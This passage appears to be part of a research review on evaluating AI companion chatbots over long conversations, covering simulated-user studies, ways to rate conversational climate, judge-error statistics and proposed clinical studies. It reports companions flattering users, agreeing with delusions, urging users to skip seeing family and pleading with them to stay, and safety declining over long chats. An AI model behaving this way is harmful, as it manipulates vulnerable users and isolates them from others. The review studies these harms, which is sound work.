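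It is less clear whether a model needs regular reminders to stay careful. Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Periodic reminders lowered a score for endorsing unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from -1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety instruction seemed to work about as well. Repeated reminders should work better if a long history steadily erodes a model's caution, but nine simulated users and 12 turns are too few to rule out such erosion.

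### Simulating a month with a companion

Unlike a replayed conversation, one with a simulated user can develop in a new direction because the user responds to what the companion writes. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 days of interaction between a companion and a child, teenager or young adult, using a three-part framework called Theater-Stage-Judge.

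Theater generates each day's events, such as a quarrel at school, and supplies memories of earlier days. Stage simulates the user and stores their state of mind as numbers between 0 and 1 for qualities such as separation anxiety and the craving for attachment. At the end of each day, a language model reads the conversation and moves each number up or down by at most 0.2. Another model turns the new numbers into an inner monologue, and a third uses the monologue to write the user's messages for the next day. Judge uses a model to score the companion's behaviour each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

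The researchers tested six models on 24 risks, with users at three levels of vulnerability. They ran 432 trials covering 12,960 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. They conclude that short tests systematically underestimate risk and that testers need about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, for a stable estimate.

The main evidence is the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its first-day score. By Day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6% (GPT-4o). About half of the companions appear to have become less safe.

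However, the share would fall even if no companion ever changed. Suppose a companion scores 2, 3 or 4 at random each day, with equal chances. The share starts at 100%, because on the first day the average so far is the first score. By Day 30, the average will be close to 3. It will be below the first score in nearly all the trials that started with a 4, at or above it in all those that started with a 2, and at or above it in about half of those that started with a 3, so the share will be about half. If the companion scored 4 on 60% of days and 1 on the rest, the share would fall to about 40%.

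The six models in the study averaged 47%, but chance alone could produce an average that low. The 20-day estimate has the same problem, because it marks where the curve flattens, and a running average flattens as more days are added. The companions may still have become less safe. Comparing their average scores in the first and last weeks would test this more directly.

Shen and colleagues also tried to detect replies that seem acceptable at the time but lead to trouble. When a day scored 0 or 1, the judge looked back for earlier replies that might have started the problem, and the researchers took a point off the score for each day with such a reply. This is close to what a rater of conversational climate would need to do. But because these deductions depend on what happened later, the lowered scores can't be used as evidence that the earlier replies caused it.

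The average scores are more useful because they do not depend on a trend. Companions to young adults scored 1.92 for encouraging the user's independence and 2.06 for helping the user connect with other people, the lowest scores among the 24 risks. A 2 means a reply breaks no rule but is vague or evasive, so a companion that scores 2 every day for a month would pass many single-turn tests.

### Simulated users on Replika and Character.AI

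Most of these tests used general models or models told to act like companions. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested two real companion apps in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. The researchers created nine simulated users, eight of whom had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner.

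Each simulated user first got to know Replika through small talk about family, work and hobbies. The researchers then steered the conversation through risky situations, with up to 15 turns for each. Some of the 25 situations were specific to a condition, and others were common to all users, such as sharing bank details. A model judge classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful across 1,674 pairs of messages, and 35.7% of Character.AI's across 1,586.

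The rate depended heavily on the situation. On Replika it was 62.5% when users with an eating disorder planned to make up for having eaten, 46.9% when depressed users were withdrawing from other people, and zero when users expressed active suicidal thoughts. Replika may have strong safeguards for suicide but weak ones for less obvious problems, although each situation involved a small number of replies.

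Most of the harmful replies were warm. About 91% of Replika's messages supported the user or mirrored what the user had written. When a user said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of these supportive replies were harmful. To a depressed user who was pulling away from others, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The companion that keeps advising a woman to skip dinner with her sister encourages the same withdrawal less bluntly.

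The study shows that these apps often respond badly to vulnerable users, but it doesn't show that the harm builds up, because the judge assessed each reply in light of the user's previous message and the situation. A tester could probably recognise many of the harmful replies from a single exchange. To show that the longer conversations were necessary, the researchers would have had to send the same risky messages to a new Replika account and compare the replies.

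*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that, in tests of nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, risk typically accumulated over several turns rather than coming from one catastrophic reply. However, the simulated users were deliberately trying to provoke failures. If a user's requests become riskier, the replies may too, even if the chatbot is just as careful as before.

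A fixed script avoids this problem because every model gets the same messages, but those messages stay the same even when a chatbot says something unexpected. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses both methods, with some virtual patients who follow a set progression and others who adapt their questions to find a chatbot's weak points.

### What simulated users cannot show

A language model playing a user may not stay in character for a month. It may become more polite or sound more like an assistant, and a tester could mistake this drift for an effect of the companion. Juneja and Lomidze had a second model check every message from their simulated users and request up to two rewrites when a message did not fit the character. They also tried seven models before choosing one that would not interrupt the role-play with safety warnings. These precautions help, but drift has more time to develop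 in longer simulations.

Simulated users can also be stereotypes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that language models misrepresent people from marginalised groups and portray them as too similar. The simulated users in the Replika test all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition on standard questionnaires. A real person with depression has better and worse weeks, and may spend most evenings talking to a companion about football. A test made up mainly of risky situations can show which companions handle them badly, but not how often a real user would get a harmful reply.

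The main limitation is that simulated users can't be harmed, for example by losing sleep or neglecting friends. In the 30-day study, a language model raises a simulated user's separation anxiety after reading the conversation. This is a prediction about people, based on what the model learned in training, and researchers would have to check it against real users. Simulated users also keep talking for as long as the researchers want, whereas many real users get bored and leave, as most of the Replika group did after their three-week trial.

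Simulations are still useful for studying how chatbots behave. Researchers can expose a simulated child to a companion that would be unethical to give a real child, and can test every model in the same situations. Aquilina and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their work measured how chatbots respond, not whether the responses would worsen anyone's psychosis.

### Which gaps have the studies shown?

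There is good evidence that some models behave worse as a conversation grows and that single-turn tests can miss this decline. The evidence includes OpenAI's own test of GPT-5 and the replayed conversations with GPT-5.4. The decline does not affect every model or every kind of behaviour. In the replay test it was much smaller than the differences between models, so a single-turn test may still identify the most dangerous ones. The longest of these tests covered a few hundred messages, so they do not show what happens over months, especially when a companion relies on saved memories. Peart and colleagues found a related gap that may be larger, since four of their six models almost never responded adequately when warning signs were spread out.

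A single-turn test cannot detect a harmful pattern made up of acceptable replies, such as repeated advice to turn down invitations. But no known study has taken replies that each passed such a test and shown that the whole conversation harmed the user. The closest evidence is the "narrative debt" in *Lost in Delusion*, which is a correlation in simulated conversations. It is unknown how much harm single-turn tests miss in this way.

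A test that examines only a model's messages can't detect changes in the user, however many turns it lasts. The trials that measured people found small shifts in whom they wanted to ask for advice, and found that a chatbot's style had little effect on mental health within a month.

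## How could the climate of a months-long chat log be rated?

To learn whether a companion's tone affects its users, researchers would first have to reduce thousands of messages to a few scores that are comparable across users. No established scale does this for conversational climate. The procedure below, invented for illustration, borrows from EE coding and studies of chat logs, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

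### Choosing behaviours and writing the rules

The illustration uses five behaviours. Criticism and hostility come from EE. Possessiveness replaces overinvolvement, because a companion can claim the user's time but has no life of its own to sacrifice. The illustration adds unwarranted agreement, whose absence is the most serious gap in EE, and encouragement of outside ties, which credits a companion for sending the user back to other people. The example messages are invented.

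| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "You never think before you act." | "I don't think you should resign today." |
| Hostility | "Nobody could put up with you." | "That was an unkind thing to say to her." |
| Possessiveness | "Skip the dinner. You've got me." | "You sound ill. Could you see them next week?" |
| Unwarranted agreement | "You're right, the neighbours are spying on you." | "That sounds frightening." |
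| Encouragement of outside ties | "Ring your sister. She'd want to know." | "Your sister sounds nice." |

Each behaviour gets its own score. Adding the scores together would repeat the choice that critics of expressed emotion (EE) objected to, and nobody yet knows where to set a cut-off.

The codebook that Moore and colleagues wrote for their chat logs offers a workable format. Each entry gives a definition and examples, lists what to include and exclude, and explains why some messages don't match. A message counts as claiming a unique connection only if it makes an explicit comparison with other people, so "I'm the only one who gets you" counts but "You're my everything" does not.

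A rule that strict is easy to apply, but it would miss the companion that told a tired woman to stay in and talk instead of going to dinner. A possessiveness rule could instead count any message that advises against seeing someone or asks the user to stay, unless the user gives a good reason, such as being ill or afraid of that person.

EE coders have had to make similar distinctions. *Maternal assessments of family climate in mother-child dyads* describes a manual that separates overt criticism, such as "I don't like", from covert criticism, such as "She is too ambitious". Before starting, raters of companions would need to decide which kind to count.

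Raters also need to see what came before a message. In Inspire the Mind's *We Need to Talk About Expressed Emotion*, a researcher at King's College London gives the example of a parent who calls her daughter "a right little madam". The phrase sounds harsh alone, but not when said with a laugh after a string of compliments. Moore and colleagues showed their raters the three preceding messages. That is usually enough to recognise an insult, but not always enough to judge whether the companion's agreement was warranted. If a user mentioned in March that his doctor was treating him for paranoia, a rater who reads only four messages from May can't know that the companion had reason to doubt the story about the neighbours. Raters could instead read whole sessions, along with a short list of facts the user had disclosed earlier.

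Raters should mark which messages are role-play so that researchers can run the analysis with and without them. Researchers then don't have to decide in advance whether a jealous character the user asked for is part of the climate.

### Training raters and checking that they agree

Research on EE suggests how much training raters would need. In a British study of twins, two raters trained for two weeks and then separately coded recordings of mothers talking about 40 children. Their scores correlated at .84 for negativity and .90 for warmth, according to *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*. The raters knew nothing else about the families. Raters of companion logs should likewise not know what happened to the user, because knowing that a user was later hospitalized could lead them to see a harmless message as threatening.

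For rare behaviours, the percentage of messages on which raters agree is misleading. Suppose two raters read 1,000 messages and each marks 10 as possessive, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 990 messages, or 99%, mainly because both left nearly everything unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

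Two people who each marked 1% of messages at random would agree 98.02% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Possessiveness may be the hardest of the five to rate. *Expressed Emotion in Adolescent Suicidal Ideation* cites kappas of 0.73 to 0.79 for most parts of a speech-sample measure for parents, but only 0.19 for overinvolvement. In the chat-log study, raters had an overall kappa of 0.61. They agreed very well on whether a chatbot had discouraged self-harm (0.93), moderately on claims of a unique connection (0.56), and hardly at all on expressions of non-romantic affection (0.11). These last three figures are rough because each comes from only 20 messages.

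When agreement is poor, the team should discuss the disputed messages, rewrite the rule and try again on new ones. If raters still can't agree on a behaviour after several rounds, the team should drop it from the rating.

### Choosing which sessions to read

Suppose a user has three sessions a week for 12 weeks and receives 30 messages from the companion in each, for a total of 1,080. A rater could read one randomly chosen session from each week, which comes to 360 messages. Sampling every week keeps one bad fortnight of constant chatting from dominating the score. The rater should read each session to the end, since a companion's pleas to stay tend to come after the user says goodbye.

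This sample is large enough to estimate the rate of common behaviours. If the companion agrees without good reason in 20% of its messages, the rater will see about 72 examples. But if 1% of messages are possessive, the rater can expect only three or four, and by chance the sample could contain anywhere from one to eight, giving an estimated rate between 0.3% and 2.2%. If possessive messages come in clusters, the estimate is even less precise.

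Researchers also have to decide which messages to rate. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or ask for another reply. Moore and colleagues kept only one branch. That is sensible for following a conversation, but it can leave out a cruel reply that the user read before asking for a different one. A climate rating should include such replies where the export preserves them.

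### Early attempts to automate EE ratings

Reading every message would solve the sampling problem, but people read too slowly to do this for many users. EE researchers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because transcribing and coding a five-minute recording can take hours, so several teams have tried to automate the work.

*Machine learning approach to measurement of criticism* (2021) used software to rate criticism in transcripts of 298 mothers talking about their adult children with schizophrenia. Given one mother whom human coders had rated high in criticism and one they had rated low, the software would rank them correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

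The first version of *Automatic Detection of Expressed Emotion from Five-Minute Speech Samples*, from 2022, classified mothers' warmth as low, moderate or high from 37 recordings. Its F1 score, which combines how often the software's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 61.5%. An extended version from 2024 used 52 recordings, each covering a pair of twins, and reached 64.7%. In a typical run using only the sound of the voice, the software classified 67 of 104 samples correctly, compared with the 48 it would have got right by labelling every sample "low".

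Firth, Cummins and colleagues, in *Developing an AI-driven tool to analyse expressed emotion in parental speech*, used 240 recordings from the same twin study to try to separate mothers who expressed little negativity from those who expressed more. The version they considered most stable was right 65.4% of the time. However, human raters had put 160 of the 240 recordings in the more negative group, so software that put every recording in that group would have been right 66.7% of the time. Another version reached 71.7%, but it recognised only 24% of the less negative recordings. A companion rating could fail in the same way, because a judge that never flagged possessiveness would be 99% accurate if 1% of messages were possessive.

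The recordings were on 20-year-old cassettes, which made the task harder. Companion logs are already clean text, but they lack tone of voice, which was somewhat more informative than words in the 2024 study (64.3% compared with 60.4%).

### What language models have achieved since

As of December 2026, no known study has tested a current general-purpose language model on EE itself. Results on related tasks are better than the early EE results, though the two are not directly comparable.

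Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, had language models score interview transcripts from 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia on a standard symptom scale. Although the interviewers had not been following the questions for that scale, the models' scores agreed with the clinical assessments at 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is close to how well human raters agree with each other.

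Models also judge empathy in text conversations almost as well as experts and much better than untrained people, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). Judging empathy is closer to rating a companion, because it concerns how one party treats the other.

Model judges do worse when the rules call for interpretation. In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026), models applied a manual for coding the behaviour of autistic children. They did well on verbal exchange but worse on unusual speech patterns, and had trouble applying the manual's criteria to ambiguous evidence. A model judge may therefore be better at spotting insults than at deciding whether agreement was warranted.

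The choice of judge can also affect the score (see *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, 2026). If researchers switch to a newer judge halfway through a study, every companion may seem to change its tone on the same day. They should use one version throughout or rate the whole log again with the new one.

To rate the climate, the judge would read one message at a time with its context and check for one behaviour per request. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) supports keeping requests simple, since more complex instructions made GPT-4's ratings worse. Taking the majority answer from five runs improved the ratings. Repeated runs cancel out random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

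Moore and colleagues had their judge, a version of Gemini 3, quote the words that supported each decision. These quotations are useful because a person can check them quickly. A message counted as a match if it scored at least 7 out of 10, or 9 for the most sensitive behaviours. The judge's kappa with the majority of human raters was 0.57, not far below the raters' agreement with each other.

### An evaluator for parasocial cues

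A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or public figure. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether a model can detect one forming. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. The user and chatbot formed a parasocial relationship in ten of them, the chatbot was only sycophantic in another ten, and the last ten had neither problem. After each message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the conversation up to that point and voted five times on whether the relationship was parasocial.

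| Votes needed to flag a conversation | Parasocial conversations flagged | Sycophantic conversations wrongly flagged | Other conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row may overstate the evaluator's accuracy. The test included only 20 harmless conversations, and an evaluator that wrongly flags 14% of such conversations would still flag none of the 20 about one time in 20. Models from the same family also wrote and judged the conversations, so the examples may have been unusually easy to recognise.

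Under the strictest rule, the evaluator spotted every parasocial conversation within three messages, which suggests that these conversations were obviously parasocial from the start and did not show an attachment forming slowly. Four of the ten flags came in response to something the user wrote, such as "You're the only source I trust now." A climate rating would have to exclude these flags, because it covers only the companion's behaviour.

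In the other two rows, the evaluator easily mistook flattery for attachment, and a judge could likewise confuse unwarranted agreement with possessiveness. Researchers should test the judge on messages that show only one of the two.

### How a judge's mistakes distort rare behaviours

Even a fairly accurate judge can give badly wrong results for a rare behaviour. Suppose a log contains 5,000 messages from the companion, of which 50 (1%) are truly possessive. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the possessive messages, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

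| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not possessive | About 248 | About 4,702 | 4,950 |
| Total | About 288 | About 4,712 | 5,000 |

The judge flags about 288 messages, but only 40 of them (14%) are possessive. As a result, 5.75% of the log appears possessive, nearly six times the true rate.

The mistakes also make differences between companions look smaller. If another companion were possessive in 2% of its messages, the judge would flag 6.5% of all its messages. That companion would be twice as possessive as the first, but its share of flagged messages would be only slightly higher.

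If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075 / 0.75, which is 1%.

The correction works only if the specificity is known almost exactly. Suppose researchers believe it is 95% but it is really 94%. The judge will flag 6.74% of messages, and the formula will estimate the true rate at 2.3%. If the specificity is really 96%, the formula will give a rate below zero. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to code about 7,300 harmless messages, more than the whole log contains.

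A safer method is to have people read all 288 flagged messages. They would confirm 40, and dividing 40 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80 gives the correct total of 50. The sensitivity is hard to measure, because the ten missed messages are scattered among more than 4,700 unflagged messages, and a random check of 500 would find about one. Researchers could estimate the sensitivity by pooling checks from many users' logs, provided the judge misses about the same share in each.

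These numbers are no worse than real ones. In a check by Moore and colleagues, 280 of the messages were chosen at random. Their judge flagged 49 of these, 19 of them correctly, and missed six others that the human raters had marked. The researchers also reviewed all 133 messages that the judge had marked as expressing a user's violent thoughts, and confirmed 82.

### Rate and exposure

Reliable counts can describe either how often a behaviour occurs in a given amount of conversation (rate) or how much of it the user receives in total (exposure).

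Suppose Anna talks to her companion for one hour a week and receives two possessive messages an hour. Over 12 weeks, she receives 24. Ben talks to his for 20 hours a week and receives one an hour, so he receives 240 over the same period. Ben has received ten times as many possessive messages as Anna, even though her companion sends them at twice the hourly rate.

We don't know which number matters more. Ben is at greater risk if possessive messages do harm by accumulating, but Anna may be at greater risk if the harm depends on what the relationship is usually like. The London studies give some reason to record both numbers, because long contact was associated with more relapse only in high-EE households.

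Exposure is also harder to interpret than a rate because it depends more on how long Ben chats, and he may chat so much because he is lonely.

For at least possessiveness and encouragement of outside ties, raters should report how often a behaviour occurred as a share of the occasions on which it could have occurred, rather than as a share of all messages. A companion can hardly discourage a user from seeing friends if the user never mentions any. In the case of the dinner invitations, "20 out of 22 invitations" is much more informative than "20 out of several thousand messages".

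### Why calendar time matters

A rating should also record the share of weeks in which a behaviour occurred, because neither a rate nor a total shows how the behaviour was spread over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who gives ten signs of distress, either in one chat or over ten weekly sessions, and the same distinction applies to what the companion writes. Ten possessive messages on one evening may be a malfunction or a scene in a story, but one every week for ten weeks is part of the climate. The total is ten in both cases, but the behaviour occurs in one week out of ten in the first and in every week in the second.

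Timing can also change the meaning of a single message. "I miss you" is strange two minutes after someone installs an app and fairly ordinary after a month's absence. Raters therefore need to see the date and time of each message.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which language models reason poorly about elapsed time, even when given exact times. Ordinary software should therefore calculate the gaps and weekly totals, leaving the judge to label the messages. This requires logs with timestamps, which not every user can provide. Moore and colleagues could not tell how many days the log covered for eight of their 19 participants, because formats such as PDF don't preserve message times.

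Therapy research shows that messages can be analysed by date on a large scale. *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 weeks of messages from 12,043 patients to their therapists. A small language model scored each message for seven emotions, and a second program sorted the patients into two groups by how these emotions changed, allowing for the irregular gaps between messages.

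One group had 13% higher odds of worsening depression than the other. Because about a fifth of all patients got worse, this is a difference of only about two percentage points. The researchers rated the patients' writing rather than the therapists', so the result isn't evidence about climate, but a similar method could track a companion's tone from week to week.

### Would a short sample be enough?

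A few sessions with a companion may predict outcomes as well as the whole log does, in which case rating the rest would be unnecessary. EE rated from an interview of an hour or two predicted relapse over nine months. *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* reviews four studies that tested whether EE in even shorter samples of parents' speech predicted depression or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in their children much later.

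Parents and young people who discussed the King's College project doubted that five minutes of speech could capture a relationship, according to NCB's *A.I. analysis of ‘expressed emotion’*. They are probably right, but a measure can predict an outcome without capturing the whole relationship.

A better objection is that the questions in an EE interview lead the relative to sum up a long period and to cover the subjects most likely to bring out criticism, while a random session with a companion may be entirely about football. A fairer equivalent would be a selection of revealing moments, such as goodbyes, mentions of friends and times when the user was upset.

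How many sessions are enough depends on how much they resemble one another. If scores from single sessions with the same companion have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k sessions is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means how closely that average would correlate with an average from k other sessions. If r is .3, a figure chosen only for illustration, four sessions give a reliability of .63 and 12 give .84, with little gain from adding more.

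The formula assumes that the companion's tone is stable. A sample from January can't reveal a change that came with a new model in March, and a handful of sessions may include only one or two of the 22 invitations. Researchers would need to rate complete logs for an initial group of users, then find the smallest sample that ranks those users in nearly the same order as the full logs do. If 12 sessions were enough, later studies could ask each person for 12 sessions instead of a year of private messages.

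## What study would show whether the rating predicts harm?

A climate rating could be reliable yet unrelated to anyone's health. A study based on the London studies could test for a connection by rating the companion's messages soon after each patient recovers from an episode of illness, then following the patients for nine months to see who relapses. No known study has done this, so the design below is a proposal.

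### Whom to follow, and for how long

The participants would be patients who had recovered within the past few weeks and talked to a companion at least once a week. Depression would be a sensible starting point because it is probably more common among companion users than schizophrenia and has shown a stronger link between EE and relapse. Patients recovering from psychosis would need a separate study, because a companion that agrees too readily may be more dangerous to someone prone to delusions.

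Raters could rate the messages from the first four weeks after recovery. Many logs go back to before the episode, but raters should ignore those older messages because the companion may have been responding to the illness. At three sessions a week, four weeks gives 12 sessions, which may be enough for a fairly reliable score. The nine months of follow-up would begin when the four weeks end. Otherwise, the rating for a patient who relapsed in week three would cover messages written after the relapse.

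Assessors would interview every participant once a month without knowing the rating. Otherwise, an assessor who knew that a patient's companion begged her to stay in every evening might count an ordinary bad fortnight as a relapse. Researchers could not measure the outcome from the log, because a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

The main outcome would be relapse, defined, for example, as two weeks of symptoms that meet the criteria for depression. Researchers would also record readmission, self-harm, sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. They should fix the main outcome, its definition and one main climate score before they start. The score might be possessiveness for depression and unwarranted agreement for psychosis. If they tested ten unrelated outcomes and the rating predicted none of them, they would still have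 a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result.

### What else could explain a link

A patient who has only partly recovered is more likely to relapse, and may also write sadder messages that draw more clinging replies. Researchers would therefore measure symptoms at the start, along with the number of earlier episodes, medication, sleep and the tone of the user's own messages. Sleep and medication matter because either could explain the second episode of the woman who believed she was in contact with her dead brother.

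The climate at home matters too, so relatives could give a Five-Minute Speech Sample, and every patient could rate how critical the people closest to them are. Researchers could also use these measures to test the idea that companions offer a refuge from critical families.

The analysis should adjust only for what was true at the start of the study. Suppose a companion persuades a man to skip his tablets and he relapses. Adjusting for the doses he missed during the follow-up would attribute his relapse to the missed doses and make the companion look harmless. Later changes in medication or sleep need a separate analysis, as possible steps between the companion's messages and the relapse.

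### What the rating has to beat

Rating months of private messages is expensive and intrusive, so it is worth doing only if it predicts relapse better than cheaper measures do. The cheapest measure is hours of use, which a phone can record without anyone reading the messages.

Another possible predictor is the model's score on a single-turn safety test. It is a weak one, because everyone who uses the same version of the model gets the same score, so it cannot predict which of them will relapse. A tougher comparison would use the patient's own log. A judge would read each of the companion's messages without context and count the ones that fail. If that count predicted relapse as well as the climate rating did, there would be no need to look for patterns across months. If the climate rating did better, that would be the first direct evidence that single-turn tests miss something that matters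 to patients' health.

Researchers should also ask patients to rate their companion on a ten-point scale, since Hooley and Teasdale's single question about spouses predicted relapse better than the full interview did. If a question such as "How hard does your companion make it to leave?" predicted harm as well as the log did, patients would not have to hand over their messages.

Researchers could compare the measures by how often each assigns a higher risk to a patient who relapsed than to one who did not. Suppose symptoms, medication, hours of use and single-turn scores together get this right 70% of the time. If adding the climate rating raised this to 71%, the gain would hardly justify reading people's private conversations, but a rise to 78% might. The comparison has to use patients whose results were not used to build the prediction, because almost any extra measure seems to help when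 tested on the data it was fitted to.

### How many people the study needs

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five, and would find a difference one time in 20 if none existed. For two groups of equal size with relapse rates p1 and p2, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

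n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If 30% of patients with low-scoring companions relapse and 50% of those with high-scoring companions do, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. A slightly more exact version gives 93.

| Rate with low-scoring companions | Rate with high-scoring companions | People per group |
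|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 35% | 45% | 376 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The second row may be more realistic, because it corresponds to a correlation of about .10, the same size as the effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction in the three-week trial.

The third row could describe psychiatric admissions among ordinary users. The risk doubles, but researchers would need about 4,600 people and all their logs. They would record about 70 admissions, close to the 74 relapses they could expect from the 186 recovering patients in the first row. The number of people who have the outcome matters most, so recruiting people already at high risk is far more efficient.

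Even the smallest of these studies would be hard to recruit for. Nobody has set a cut-off for a high score, so researchers might compare the top fifth of companions with the rest. Those unequal groups would raise the number of participants needed from 186 to about 285, and if a fifth dropped out, the study would have to start with about 356. If one recovering patient in five uses a companion every week and half of those agree to share their logs, the team would have to approach more than 3,500 patients, which would take several hospitals.

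### Comparing people with themselves

A study that rates the log once and then follows the patients can show that the climate came before the relapse, but it cannot rule out that some patients would have relapsed anyway and had always tended to draw worse replies.

Comparing each person with themselves over time removes part of this problem. Participants would fill in a short weekly questionnaire on mood and sleep, and raters would score the companion's messages from the same week. Researchers could test whether a participant feels worse after weeks in which the companion's messages contained more pleading than usual. The participant's diagnosis, upbringing and personality are the same every week, so they cannot explain the difference. The method suits mood and sleep better than relapse, since few patients will relapse more than once in nine months.

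Weekly scores also show which change tends to come first. If a user's low mood usually precedes the companion's pleading, the companion is probably reacting to her. If the pleading usually comes first, there is stronger evidence that the companion is harming her, although an event such as losing her job could still cause both, with the pleading appearing sooner.

Software updates offer a better comparison. When a company replaces the model behind a companion, the conversational climate changes for thousands of users on the same day, for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Researchers could compare the same users before and after the update, and use people on another app as a comparison group to account for the effects of the season and the news. But losing a familiar companion can itself be upsetting, as it was for many Replika users, so even a healthier model could seem harmful for the first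 few weeks.

### Randomising towards a safer companion

Only random assignment deals with causes that nobody thought to measure. No ethics committee should allow researchers to give recovering patients a companion that insults them or endorses their delusions. Researchers can instead randomly assign some patients to a companion designed to do less of this, much as the family treatment trials tried to lower EE.

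Half of the participants would keep their usual companion. The others would get a version changed to accept a goodbye, encourage them to see other people and disagree gently when there was reason to. Both groups would have the same model, memory and crisis safeguards. An independent committee would watch the results and could stop the trial early.

Leff's team recruited only high-EE families, and a companion trial should likewise choose users whose companions already score high, because a companion that never pleads has nothing to improve. After a month, raters would check whether the two groups' climates differed. Without that check, finding no effect could mean either that climate does not matter or that the new instructions had not changed it. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used would keep the style more consistent than written instructions, but researchers can only apply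 one to a model they run themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people drop out of long trials and that participants who know researchers are logging their chats may chat differently. They see trials, studies of natural use and simulations as making up for one another's weaknesses. Here the nine-month study would show whether climate predicts relapse in ordinary use, and the trial would show whether changing the climate helps.

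### Who has the messages

Mitchell and colleagues note that companies own most of the long-term records of how people talk to chatbots. Company staff can study these records. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses conversations over time and was approved by Microsoft's internal privacy and ethics review. Outsiders usually cannot check such work against the original messages.

Companies have published mostly totals. According to Shi and colleagues, emotional support makes up about 3% of interactions in reports on ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania covers a single week, and its test of long conversations evaluates the model's replies. None of this shows whether the same people came back night after night or what happened to them.

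Some privacy methods rule out such follow-up by design. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes a way of summarising many chats so that the summaries reveal nothing about any one person's conversation. This method could help show how common pleading is on an app, but a validation study has to connect each patient's messages with that patient's health, which the method prevents.

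### Asking users to donate their chats

Researchers can ask users for their logs instead of relying on the companies. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of this kind, the chat histories of 300 people who obtained them through the right of access in European data protection law. The data contain about 825,000 pairs of messages, and participants had been active for an average of 714 days, much longer than a nine-month study needs. They received $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and other files.

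Karnam and colleagues labelled ChatGPT's messages as well as the users', and found changes that a climate rating would aim to detect. The rate at which ChatGPT presented itself in human terms doubled over the period. The share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. But participants completed only one survey, after donating their data, so the study cannot show whether these changes affected their health.

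*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offered people a playful report on their year with AI in return for their chats. The 82 participants contributed 48,495 conversations. The project analysed only what users wrote, so its results cannot be used to rate a companion.

The software flagged 73.2% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. This figure shows how often the software made its most common criticism, not how many people had a problem. The software had to produce three "red flags" for every participant, whether or not anything was wrong, and was instructed to be "witty, slightly ruthless".

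In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the earlier study of Character.AI, only about one in five participants (237 of 1,131) donated their chats, even for a $20 bonus. The donors differed from the other participants. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared established ChatGPT users who donated their logs with those who did not, and found no large differences in demographics or in how often they used ChatGPT. Patients may be less willing to donate, since chats about a breakdown are harder to share than chats about recipes and emails.

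In the same study, 76.5% of the 408 eligible donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, so logs from one service can miss part of a person's exposure. A patient might donate a harmless ChatGPT log but spend every evening on Character.AI. Researchers should ask for logs from every service a patient uses, and at least record the hours spent on those that don't allow exports.

### The cost to privacy

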